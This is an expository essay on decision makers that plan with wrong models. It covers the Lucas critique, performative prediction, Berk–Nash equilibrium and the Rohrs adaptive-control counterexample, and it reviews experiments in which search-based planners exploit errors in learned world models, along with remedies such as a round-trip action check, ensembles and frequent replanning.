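Tests on old data can miss this problem. Economists had used the main econometric models to test whether permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged, and the models all implied that it would not. Lucas showed that this calculation can find a lasting trade-off where none exists. For example, if 60% of one year's inflation typically carries over to the next, the calculated long-run slope is 40% of the short-run slope, although the true long-run effect is zero.

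A good short-term forecasting record does not show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas observed that forecasters routinely adjusted their equations when recent errors all ran in one direction. These adjustments let them follow a drifting relationship closely for a few quarters without knowing why it drifted or how a new policy would change it.

Lucas rejected as "both false and misleading" some advisers' hope that behaviour would change slowly enough for the models to remain useful in the short run. Some changes are immediate, as when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge and people start spending a larger share of what they have left. Planners' objectives should also account for slow changes, but they rarely do. Lucas gave the inflation of the time as an example. Phillips curves had roughly forecast its first phase, but not the unfavourable shift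 in the curve that followed.

Leaving out people's response to a policy can also make the policy look less effective than it is. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might stimulate investment several times more than a standard estimate implied. He proposed treating a policy as a rule and estimating how behaviour varies with the rule, which is possible only if people know and understand the rule. His argument shows that the old equations will shift, but not how far or how fast in any particular case.

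### Predictions that change what they predict

A planner could respond by refitting the model after every change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this process converges, and to what, in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

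Their analysis distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if refitting it to the data its own use produces gives the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average error when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would produce.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. A model predicts the toss from a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The predicted chance of heads is ½ + θX, while the true chance is ½ + μX + λθX, so λ is the strength with which the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. Each round of refitting replaces θ with μ + λθ. If μ and λ are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, refitting gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − λ) = 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads.

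The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2λ), or 0.33. With this value, the model predicts heads with 83% probability, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The prediction is too confident, but it makes the toss less random, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Refitting never reaches this value, because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change the data.

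Refitting converges if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Let λ now be the most that the distribution of the data can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Let m be the least curvature of the error function, and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting leads to a single stable model if

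λ < m/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most λβ/m. At or above the threshold, refitting may never settle.

The dispatcher's software would face this problem if a map service reported the true travel time on road A every evening. Road A takes 10 minutes with no vans on it, so the software sends all 20 that way. Road A then takes 50 minutes, so the software sends every van by road B the next day, and the two plans alternate indefinitely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a variant that slows refitting and prevents large jumps between rounds.

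A stable model can still have high error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when λ is small, provided the error function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for λ between m/(2β) and m/β, methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest error. An accurate model can also be harmful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. For example, a bank with a stable model may accurately predict defaults that its own interest rates helped to cause.

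### Which wrong models survive their own data

Refitting uses only the latest data. A planner may instead keep all the data and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it cannot learn the truth this way if it has ruled the truth out. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes an equilibrium where such a planner can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the planner's strategy is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the one, among those it considers possible, that best fits the data the strategy produces.

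Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, this is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the planner's belief. The average over actions is weighted by how often the planner takes each one, so the data don't constrain beliefs about actions the planner never takes. They proved that at least one equilibrium always exists and that if learners' behaviour settles down, it does so at an equilibrium.

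In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Buyers take 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are outside those ranges.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the belief that fits best is a = 40 and b = 3. This belief predicts sales at that price exactly, but it also predicts that a price of 10 would sell 10 units, for a revenue of 100. So the monopolist tries charging 10, sells only 2 units and revises the belief. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36 and believes that either price will bring in about 66.7. Charging 10 brings in 20 every time, but the monopolist keeps trying it no matter how often this happens.

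In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify the possible outcomes when a learner has two actions and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a common method that picks a model at random in each round, with probabilities equal to the learner's current beliefs, and then acts as if that model were true. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action.

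The table below gives invented figures for a firm whose true average revenue is 10 at a high price and 12 at a low one. The firm would choose the high price if it relied on model H and the low price if it relied on model L.

| Regime | Model H predicts (high, low) | Model L predicts (high, low) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 10, 8 | 7, 12 | The firm settles on one model, and chance decides which |
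| Uniform dominance | 13, 8 | 9, 11 | The firm settles on model L |
| Self-defeating | 14, 10 | 9, 15 | The firm switches between prices for ever |

In the self-confirming regime, each model correctly predicts earnings at the price it recommends. If the firm settles on model H, it earns 10 as predicted and stops trying the low price, which would earn 12. In the self-defeating regime, each model overestimates earnings at the price it recommends, so charging that price produces evidence for the other model. The firm's losses grow in proportion to time in the self-defeating regime, and also in the self-confirming regime if it settles on the wrong price.

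The self-confirming regime fits the pattern Sutton and Barto described, in which undue pessimism about an untried option can last indefinitely. Dai and colleagues also find that, under mild symmetry assumptions, it becomes harder for beliefs to keep shifting among all the candidate models as their number grows, so beliefs should usually narrow to one model or a few.

Competition doesn't reliably remove wrong models either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) compares the payoffs of people who hold different models and meet in pairs. A wrong model can sometimes displace the correct one, but under the paper's conditions this happens only if the wrong model leaves its holders something to infer from data, instead of fixing their beliefs in advance. One application is a market where two competing firms may misjudge how demand responds to price.

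### A controller that drifts while its output looks steady

Engineers met a related problem in adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings as it runs a machine. According to Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, the dangers of this approach were known by the 1960s, when unstable adaptive control contributed to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive methods stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the machine's dynamics.

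Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) with what engineers now call the Rohrs counterexample. They corrected errors in the simulations in a 1983 report and published the final version in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

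The machine, or plant, has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

A transfer function describes how an output responds to an input over time, and s stands for the rate of change. The designer's model contains only the first factor, which describes an output that moves towards twice the input, covering about 63% of the distance in the first second. The unmodelled second factor has effects that die away within a fraction of a second, so it seems safe to ignore. The designer wants the plant to behave like a reference model, 3/(s + 3), whose output moves towards the command three times as fast as the plant's would on its own.

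The controller sets the plant's input to k_y × output + k_r × command and keeps adjusting the gains k_y and k_r, which start at −0.65 and 1.14. The tracking error is the reference model's output minus the measured output. The gain k_y changes at a rate equal to this error times the measured output, and k_r changes at a rate equal to the error times the command.

If the designer's model were complete, gains of −1 and 1.5 would reproduce the reference model exactly, and no negative k_y would make the system unstable. With the fast dynamics included, a constant k_y below about −17 makes it unstable. At that limit the plant oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

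Rohrs and colleagues first gave the controller the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, which oscillates at this frequency. The gains drifted, and the system became unstable within 20 seconds. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not make it unstable.

In the most troubling runs, Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant at 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but k_y kept drifting for several hundred seconds until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3, with a command of zero, produced the same pattern.

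k_y drifts because the adjustment rule uses the product of the measured output and the tracking error. The disturbance raises the output and lowers the error by the same amount, so the product contains minus the square of the disturbance. A square doesn't average out to zero, so this term pushes k_y down for as long as the disturbance lasts. Halving the disturbance quadruples the time until the system fails but does not prevent the failure.

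In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained why the output looked steady. A constant command determines only a relation between the two gains, not their individual values. In this plant, the output matches the command whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y, so k_y = −10 and k_r = 10.5 work as well as k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. A disturbance can push the gains along this line while the output stays close to the command, until they reach values at which the fast dynamics make the system unstable.

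Åström's main remedy was to vary the command slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains. If the command does not vary enough, the controller can add small variations of its own or stop adapting. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that varied commands could help but warned that the variation must be at low frequencies and large enough to overcome the drift. In their 1983 report, they had denied that the existing methods were serious practical alternatives to other kinds of control, but in their 1985 paper they accepted these methods where engineers could guarantee stability, perhaps by switching to a proven backup controller.

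Later repairs limit the gains or damp their movement. Nguyen's method adds a term of strength ν that pulls each gain back towards zero. If the gains adapt very quickly, the Rohrs plant becomes stable once ν exceeds 0.117. A value of 0.426 gives a 45-degree phase margin, a standard measure of how much extra delay a system can tolerate. But the output is then less accurate, settling at about 90% of a constant command by Nguyen's formula. Nguyen could calculate the 0.117 threshold only because the equation for the fast dynamics was available. An engineer who has overlooked those dynamics has to find a safe value by trial and error.

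### Whether feedback corrects the model in time

Most planners get feedback, and it leads them to correct or discard many wrong models. The van company could have seen from its weekly gains of 5, 4, 3 and 2 that losses were coming, and restarted the servicing before they began. But feedback corrects a model only if it arrives before the loss and the planner attributes it to the right cause. If vans are wearing out a bridge, for example, their travel times don't show it.

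A planner can draw the wrong conclusion even from prompt and plentiful feedback. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent and nothing the instructor says affects them, so an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by one closer to average. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises every above-average one, the next performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. The instructor, who does not allow for this effect, concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and so becomes stricter. The model includes a penalty for dishonest feedback, proportional to how far the performance was from average. With a penalty of 2 per standard deviation, the instructor ends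 up criticising about 81% of performances.

To abandon a flawed model, a planner also needs a better one to switch to. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) analyses a decision maker who drops a model only when a rival makes the observed data more likely by a set factor. A planner who has never thought of the missing dependency has no rival model that includes it.

A learner with a correct model may still fail to learn the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner who knows that outcomes are a linear function of actions, plus noise, but doesn't know the intercept or slope. In each period, the learner chooses an action, observes the outcome and updates by Bayes' rule. Learning the slope requires outcomes from different actions, but as beliefs settle, the actions settle too, and new data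 stop providing information about the slope. Kaji and colleagues proved that the probability of learning the truth is zero if the action responds smoothly to beliefs and responds to changes in the estimated slope that the current data cannot detect.

Suppose an advertiser's sales are 10 + 2x, where x is the amount of advertising, and the advertising costs x²/2. The best choice is x = 2, for a profit of 12. An advertiser who believes that sales are 11 + x will choose x = 1 and expect sales of 12. Sales do average 12, so nothing looks wrong, but profit is only 11.5. Kaji and colleagues show that a learner whose early beliefs are sufficiently concentrated near a belief like this, which the results appear to confirm, is very likely to stay there. Two learners with the same model and the same starting beliefs can end up with opposite errors because of chance differences in their early results.

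Their results cover automated systems, including AI agents that make a recurring decision and maximise each period's result. One exception is that learning can be likely under a rule that aims to keep the predicted outcome at a fixed target. The results also do not cover planners who value the information an action will bring, who are the subject of a companion paper. Such a planner might advertise more than seems best for a few weeks to see what happens, much as Åström's controller adds variations to a constant command. The extra advertising costs money now and pays off only later, so a planner with a short horizon has little reason to try it.

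### When the missing dependency does no harm

Some planners benefit from a dependency they don't know about and are never harmed by it. Suppose a dispatcher notices that vans parked at one end of the yard start more reliably on winter mornings, so he keeps the oldest vans there. He doesn't know that the morning sun reaches that end first. His ignorance is harmless because the sun will keep rising on that side, wherever he parks the vans.

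A gain from an unmodelled dependency is safe if neither the plan nor anything outside it changes the dependency within the planner's horizon. The time saved on the school route in August disappears when term begins, whatever the dispatcher does. If a neighbour built a warehouse that shaded the yard, the vans would not start as well, and the dispatcher would not know why. The extra output from inflation disappears because the policy itself changes what people expect.

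A wrong model can also lead to the right decision. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who pays a higher tax rate on each additional slice of income but believes that this rate is constant. Suppose the tax on an income z is z²/200. At an income of 50, the tax is 12.5, or 25% of income, but the tax on one more unit is about 50%. A worker who assumes that tax is a fixed percentage of income will estimate 25%, overestimate how much of any extra earnings they will keep, and work too hard. If the worker instead fits a straight line with an intercept, they will estimate a slope of about 50% and choose the right amount of work. The line is wrong at incomes far from 50, but the worker's decision depends only on the slope near 50, where the line is right.

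## Experiments with planners that use learned world models

A learned model, unlike the worker's straight-line tax schedule, may be wrong exactly where the planner relies on it. It is most accurate near its training data, but the search itself does not keep the planner near that data.

### How engineers train a world model and search it

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the result of an action. To train one, engineers record a robot or a game character acting, often at random, and store each camera image with the action that followed it. A network called the encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the predictor, calculates the next latent state from the current one and the action, and training adjusts it until its predictions closely match the recorded next states. Engineers can then simulate an untried sequence of actions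 by feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next one.

Many planners search these simulations with the cross-entropy method (CEM). Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a version that takes an image of the goal and works as follows:

1. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead.
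3. The planner gives each sequence a predicted cost, which is lower the closer the predicted result is to the goal.
4. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and refits the distribution to them, so the next draws resemble the best ones so far.
5. After 30 iterations, the planner returns the mean of the distribution as its plan.

The search therefore compares 9,000 sequences before the robot moves. Each sequence has 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block.

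Planners of this general kind work on real robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that learned to predict video from recordings of their own unattended practice, then used the predictions to put an apple on a plate and fold a pair of shorts. The paper adds that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model, which makes performance inconsistent, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

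### Fireballs that went out and a ball that passed through a cup

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on recordings of random play in a version of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The model predicted each new frame in compressed form and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller to choose the player's moves, using the model in place of the game.

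In some simulated games, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements put it out. Dharna and colleagues point out that the real game has no such effect.

The size of the failure depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
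|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who acts at random in the real game survives 210 steps on average, so the controller trained at the lowest temperature had learned nothing useful. Its prediction gap was almost 1,900 steps. The extra randomness at higher temperatures made the model harder to exploit, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 its real score fell again, and only tests in the real game could show which temperature was best.

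The fault here was bad estimation. The model had learned that the player's movements influence the fireballs, which they don't. It also lost track of how many monsters there were, but controllers trained at the higher temperatures coped with that. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the controller had access to the model's internal memory, which gave it more ways to manipulate the predictions than a player of the real game has.

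A very simple planner can find flaws in a learned world model. The controller that found these flaws calculated its moves with a single linear formula. In a car-racing experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a controller of the same design had 867 parameters, while the world model had nearly 4.8 million.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planners that used learned models with planners that used the simulator itself, on five simulated bodies. Planners that used the simulator rarely overestimated their future reward, but those that used a learned model often did, especially in tasks where two moving bodies touch. In one task, where a cup has to catch a ball, planners with learned models often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

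The model simulated the collision between the ball and the cup correctly when Lutter and colleagues gave it ordinary sequences of actions. The ball passed through the cup only under actions that the search found. The model therefore included the dependency but estimated it badly, in a place where a tiny change in position makes a large difference to the motion.

The failure was cruder with a humanoid figure: the planner found actions that left it floating in mid-air. The models' predictions for the humanoid were visibly wrong even without a planner, so this failure also came from bad estimation. Lutter and colleagues knew of one earlier system that had modelled a humanoid successfully, but it used far more data and a different kind of network, so the problem could have been either too little data or the form of the model.

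Average prediction error was a poor guide to which models would work well for planning. In the cup task, only models that predicted in coarse time steps earned a high reward, although their error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The model has to capture that the ball cannot pass through the cup, but the ball's exact path after a bounce matters much less.

### Longer searches that lose working plans

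Tian and colleagues measured how often a search ends in a plan that exploits the model, which these early observations did not show. They executed the planner's current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting position.

Tian and colleagues' clearest case is a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in the goal image. The planner searched DINO-WM, a world model that other researchers had released. Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. The predicted cost kept falling during the 30 iterations, while the true cost rose after the eleventh. When Tian and colleagues let the search run for 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 0.28.

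Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool an image classifier. In their illustration, a classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks "tabby cat" with probability 0.99.

The test measures each planner's adversarial rate. Among the problems for which at least one iteration produces a working plan, this is the fraction on which the final plan fails. On Wall, 122 of the 148 problems had a working plan at some iteration, and the final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

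They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a planner that averages its sampled plans, giving better ones more weight. The last two columns show the final plan's success rate with the planner alone and with the round-trip check, a repair that Tian and colleagues propose.

| Adversarial rate | Task | World model | Planner | Success alone | Success with check |
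|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | Cube | LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 8% | PushT | LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
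| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. Tian and colleagues conclude that only these seven planners need repair.

A low adversarial rate can occur without any exploitation. If each iteration's plan works 95% of the time, purely by chance, almost every problem will have a working plan at some iteration, and the final plan will fail on about 5% of those problems. Chance does not explain the high rates. Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. The search lowered the predicted cost as intended, but the model ranked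 the two plans in the wrong order.

The test requires no change to the planner, and Tian and colleagues say that about 50 problems are enough for a first trial. But with 30 iterations, 50 problems require 1,500 runs from controlled starting positions, which is quick in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

The planner's errors grow during the search because the candidates become more alike. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. A difference of 1 unit in predicted cost between two candidates corresponded to an average true difference of 0.85 units at iteration 10, but only 0.44 at iteration 20. This fraction plays the same role as the weight w in Smith and Winkler's correction. If the model's errors are independent of the true costs, a value of 0.44 means that the variance of the errors is about 1.3 times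 that of the true costs, so the planner is selecting mostly on error.

### Why novelty scores barely help

One safeguard is to reject any plan whose predicted future looks unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, where each later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. They evaluated a score by the probability that a random adversarial plan would score as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

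On Wall, the predicted cost scored 0.51, and the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The scores failed because the planner had optimised the predicted future to look like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as a real image would be.

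Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, where some failing plans contained unusually large actions. One such score, the share of actions outside the training range, reached 0.63 on Wall, compared with 0.56 on Cube.

Clipping, which limits every action to the range in the training data, had mixed effects for the same reason. On Wall, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were outside the range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 0.64 to 0.61. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70, so it must have removed useful plans along with the bad ones.

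### The mislabelled positions on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to an error in the released training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position stored with each image changes by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half of the true change in position. If the planner used position alone, it would choose actions totalling 10 to move the agent 10 units, and the agent would travel 20.

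The model included the dependency of position on action, but with the wrong strength. This was not misspecification, because the same network can learn the right rate. It was also not ordinary estimation error, because more recordings labelled the same way would repeat the mistake. On a sample of 50 problems, further training gave a success rate of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with corrected ones. On all 148 problems, correcting the labels with the simulator raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%.

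Standard checks had not revealed the error. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data had the same labels.

Tian and colleagues did not trace the other failures in this way. On Cube, the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, which suggests bad estimation but does not rule out a missing dependency. On Reacher, a jointed-arm task, a working plan existed for 137 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of them, and the cause is unknown.

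### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states predicted to follow from them. A small extra network learns from the training data to estimate an action from the latent states before and after it. The planner applies this network to the predicted states of each candidate plan and penalises the plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones.

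An earlier method, ACID, compared the actions one by one, which is a problem when the model predicts only one state for every five actions. An agent that takes five steps of 1 unit ends up in the same place as one that takes a single step of 5 units and then waits, so the individual actions cannot be inferred from the states before and after them. Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the total of each block of five actions. On TwoRoom, their network predicted these totals almost perfectly, but a network trained to predict the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

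Let ĉ be a candidate's predicted cost, and let r be the squared difference between the planned and estimated totals, averaged over the blocks. The planner then minimises

ĉ + λr

Here λ equals a constant β times the standard deviation of ĉ among the current candidates, divided by the standard deviation of r. This keeps the penalty in proportion to the costs. The planner will prefer a working plan to a failing one if

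λ × (r of the failing plan − r of the working plan) > ĉ of the working plan − ĉ of the failing plan

If the failing plan scores 3 units better than a plan that works, for example, its penalty must be more than 3 units larger than the working plan's. The check only has to shift the ranking in the right direction often enough, whereas a novelty score would have to identify bad plans reliably.

On Wall, the check raised the success of CEM's final plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without correcting the labels. It improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the improvement was statistically significant for five of them. It added only 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time in the two main tests. Comparing the actions one by one gave a success of 0.64 on Wall, stopping the search at its best iteration gave 0.56, and tripling the number of candidates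 gave 0.45.

Success was lower with the check for five of the six planners that did not need repair, and Tian and colleagues advise against using it on such planners. The check raised success by only 0.04 on Reacher, where the effects of the actions do not simply add up. It can also become less effective when the search is longer. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, although it did not fall on Cube.

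A plan can agree with its own prediction and still be wrong. The dispatcher's model predicted that 20 vans would arrive by road A after 20 minutes. Working backwards from that prediction recovers the plan exactly, with all 20 vans on road A. This check can expose a predicted future that, according to past data, the planned actions would not produce. It is much less suited to exposing a dependency that never showed up in those data.

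### Searches that did little harm

With DINO-WM, CEM lost none of the 46 problems it had solved on PushT (pushing an object into place) and none of the 50 on PointMaze (steering through a maze). Four more of the thirteen combinations lost 8% or less. A long search through an imperfect model can therefore still produce a plan that works, even though, by the exploitability theorem, any such model misranks some pair of policies.

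Making a world model more accurate does not always make it safer to plan with. Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, which cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's adversarial rate then rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) provides further evidence that exploitation can be mild. Its planner starts from a few plans that a trained policy proposes, then adjusts the actions in whichever direction raises the predicted reward. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual rewards on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, although the pendulum's motion is chaotic.

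Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step explain the result. The search in this experiment was also very light. The planner considered five plans of 15 steps and adjusted each one once, which takes 75 predictions per decision, while Tian and colleagues' CEM planner made 45,000 for each plan. Such a light search is unlikely to find a model's errors, so the small gaps do not show that the same model would be reliable under a heavier search.

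They published this comparison for only one task, though they say reward estimates tended to be accurate on other tasks. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, they examined TD-MPC2, an existing system that plans with a learned model. It overestimated long-run rewards early in training and underestimated them at the end. Earlier researchers had blamed such errors on a mismatch between the actions in the training data and those of the policy whose value the system estimates, so this too is a case of bad estimation.

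### Ensembles and pessimism

The most common remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measures this disagreement by the variance of the predictions. If three networks predict 9, 10 and 11, the variance is 1, and if they predict 4, 10 and 16, it is 36.

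A pessimistic planner subtracts a multiple of this number from the predicted reward. If the first plan has a predicted reward of 20, the second has 23, and the multiple is 0.1, the scores become 19.9 and 19.4. The planner therefore chooses the first plan, for which its networks' predictions differ less.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, apply pessimism to planners that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *RENEW* that MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement, while MOReL ends a simulated run once uncertainty passes a threshold. They object that both methods reject good plans along with bad ones in unfamiliar territory. Wang and colleagues add that a good threshold is hard to find, and that earlier penalties considered uncertainty only at the current step. Their own method looks several steps ahead. It avoids uncertainty in simulation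 but seeks it in the real environment, to collect data where the model is weak. They report that it nearly doubled the sample efficiency of the systems they added it to, but that figure combines the effects of caution and exploration.

The measured effects of ensembles vary widely. In experiments by Lutter and colleagues, an ensemble doubled the reward for deterministic models in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in three other tasks. Even with ensembles, the planner still failed at the humanoid task and exploited the models in the ball-and-cup task. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation".

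On Wall, Tian and colleagues raised success from 0.39 to 0.61 by penalising disagreement among five predictors, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. The extra predictors probably learned from the same mislabelled positions, in which case they would all have tended to make the same mistake.

Spieler and Behnke found that an uncertainty penalty can make a planner worse. They based the penalty on disagreement among estimates of long-run reward and added it to TD-MPC2 without retraining. Average scores fell in all three sets of tasks. In the first two sets the drop was small, from 657 to 652 and from 0.67 to 0.62. In the third, a set of humanoid tasks, the average fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because the score on one task, reaching for a point, fell from 5,037 to 399. Disagreement was still informative, since dog-running episodes with more disagreement earned much less reward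 under each of three planning methods.

Disagreement among the networks is a sign of estimation error, so it can miss an omission that they all share. The dispatcher could build five tables from five different samples of the log, and every one would give about 20 minutes for road A. The tables would therefore give nearly identical predictions for sending 20 vans that way, and a pessimistic planner would barely penalize the plan.

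### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

A rollout is a simulated run through the model. Errors have less time to build up in shorter rollouts. An imperfect model has a limited safe horizon for much the same reason. Spieler and Behnke found that planning further ahead or refining plans more sometimes lowered performance, and they suspect that inaccurate models were the cause.

Very short rollouts also cause problems, because they don't extend far enough for the planner to make a good choice. Spieler and Behnke tested an earlier method that planned only one step ahead. On three of four tasks, it scored lower on average than Dreamer, which follows a learned policy without planning at each step.

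Frequent replanning limits the damage in another way. The planner executes part of a plan, observes the result and searches again from the true state, so it can correct an error before it grows. Under the standard procedure for Wall, the planner also stops each search after 10 iterations, before its plans begin to deteriorate. CEM's first plan then solved 54% of the problems, and a second attempt raised this to 88%. Adding the round-trip check raised the total only to 89%, so replanning had removed almost all of the harm. Replanning helped less on Cube, where CEM reached 70% with replanning alone and 81% when Tian and colleagues added the check.

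Most benchmarks report success with replanning, so they do not show how often a single search goes wrong. That frequency matters if the planner's first mistake is irreversible. Replanning also does little to prevent delayed damage, such as the wear on the dispatcher's bridge, because the planner doesn't observe the damage until it is too late.

### Repairing a model from human preferences

The remedies so far change the search and leave the model as it is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct the model without recording new behaviour. In their method, RENEW, a judge compares two simulated events and picks the more realistic one. The idea is that people who could not demonstrate a task can still see at once that an object has passed through a wall.

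The wording of the question affects which simulated run a judge prefers. In a maze, one agent might reach the exit in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. A judge asked which agent did better may choose the first, which would reinforce the error, but will choose the second if asked which run is more realistic.

To learn from the answers, RENEW compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two events. If L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of these probabilities, the predicted chance that the judge will prefer the first event is

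1 / (1 + e^(L₂ − L₁))

If the model assigns a step through a wall three times the probability of a step that stops at the wall, the formula gives a 75% chance that the judge will prefer the step through the wall. When the judge prefers the step that stops, training shifts probability towards that step. RENEW queries the judge most often about situations where an ensemble's predictions differ, to avoid wasting queries on events the model already predicts well.

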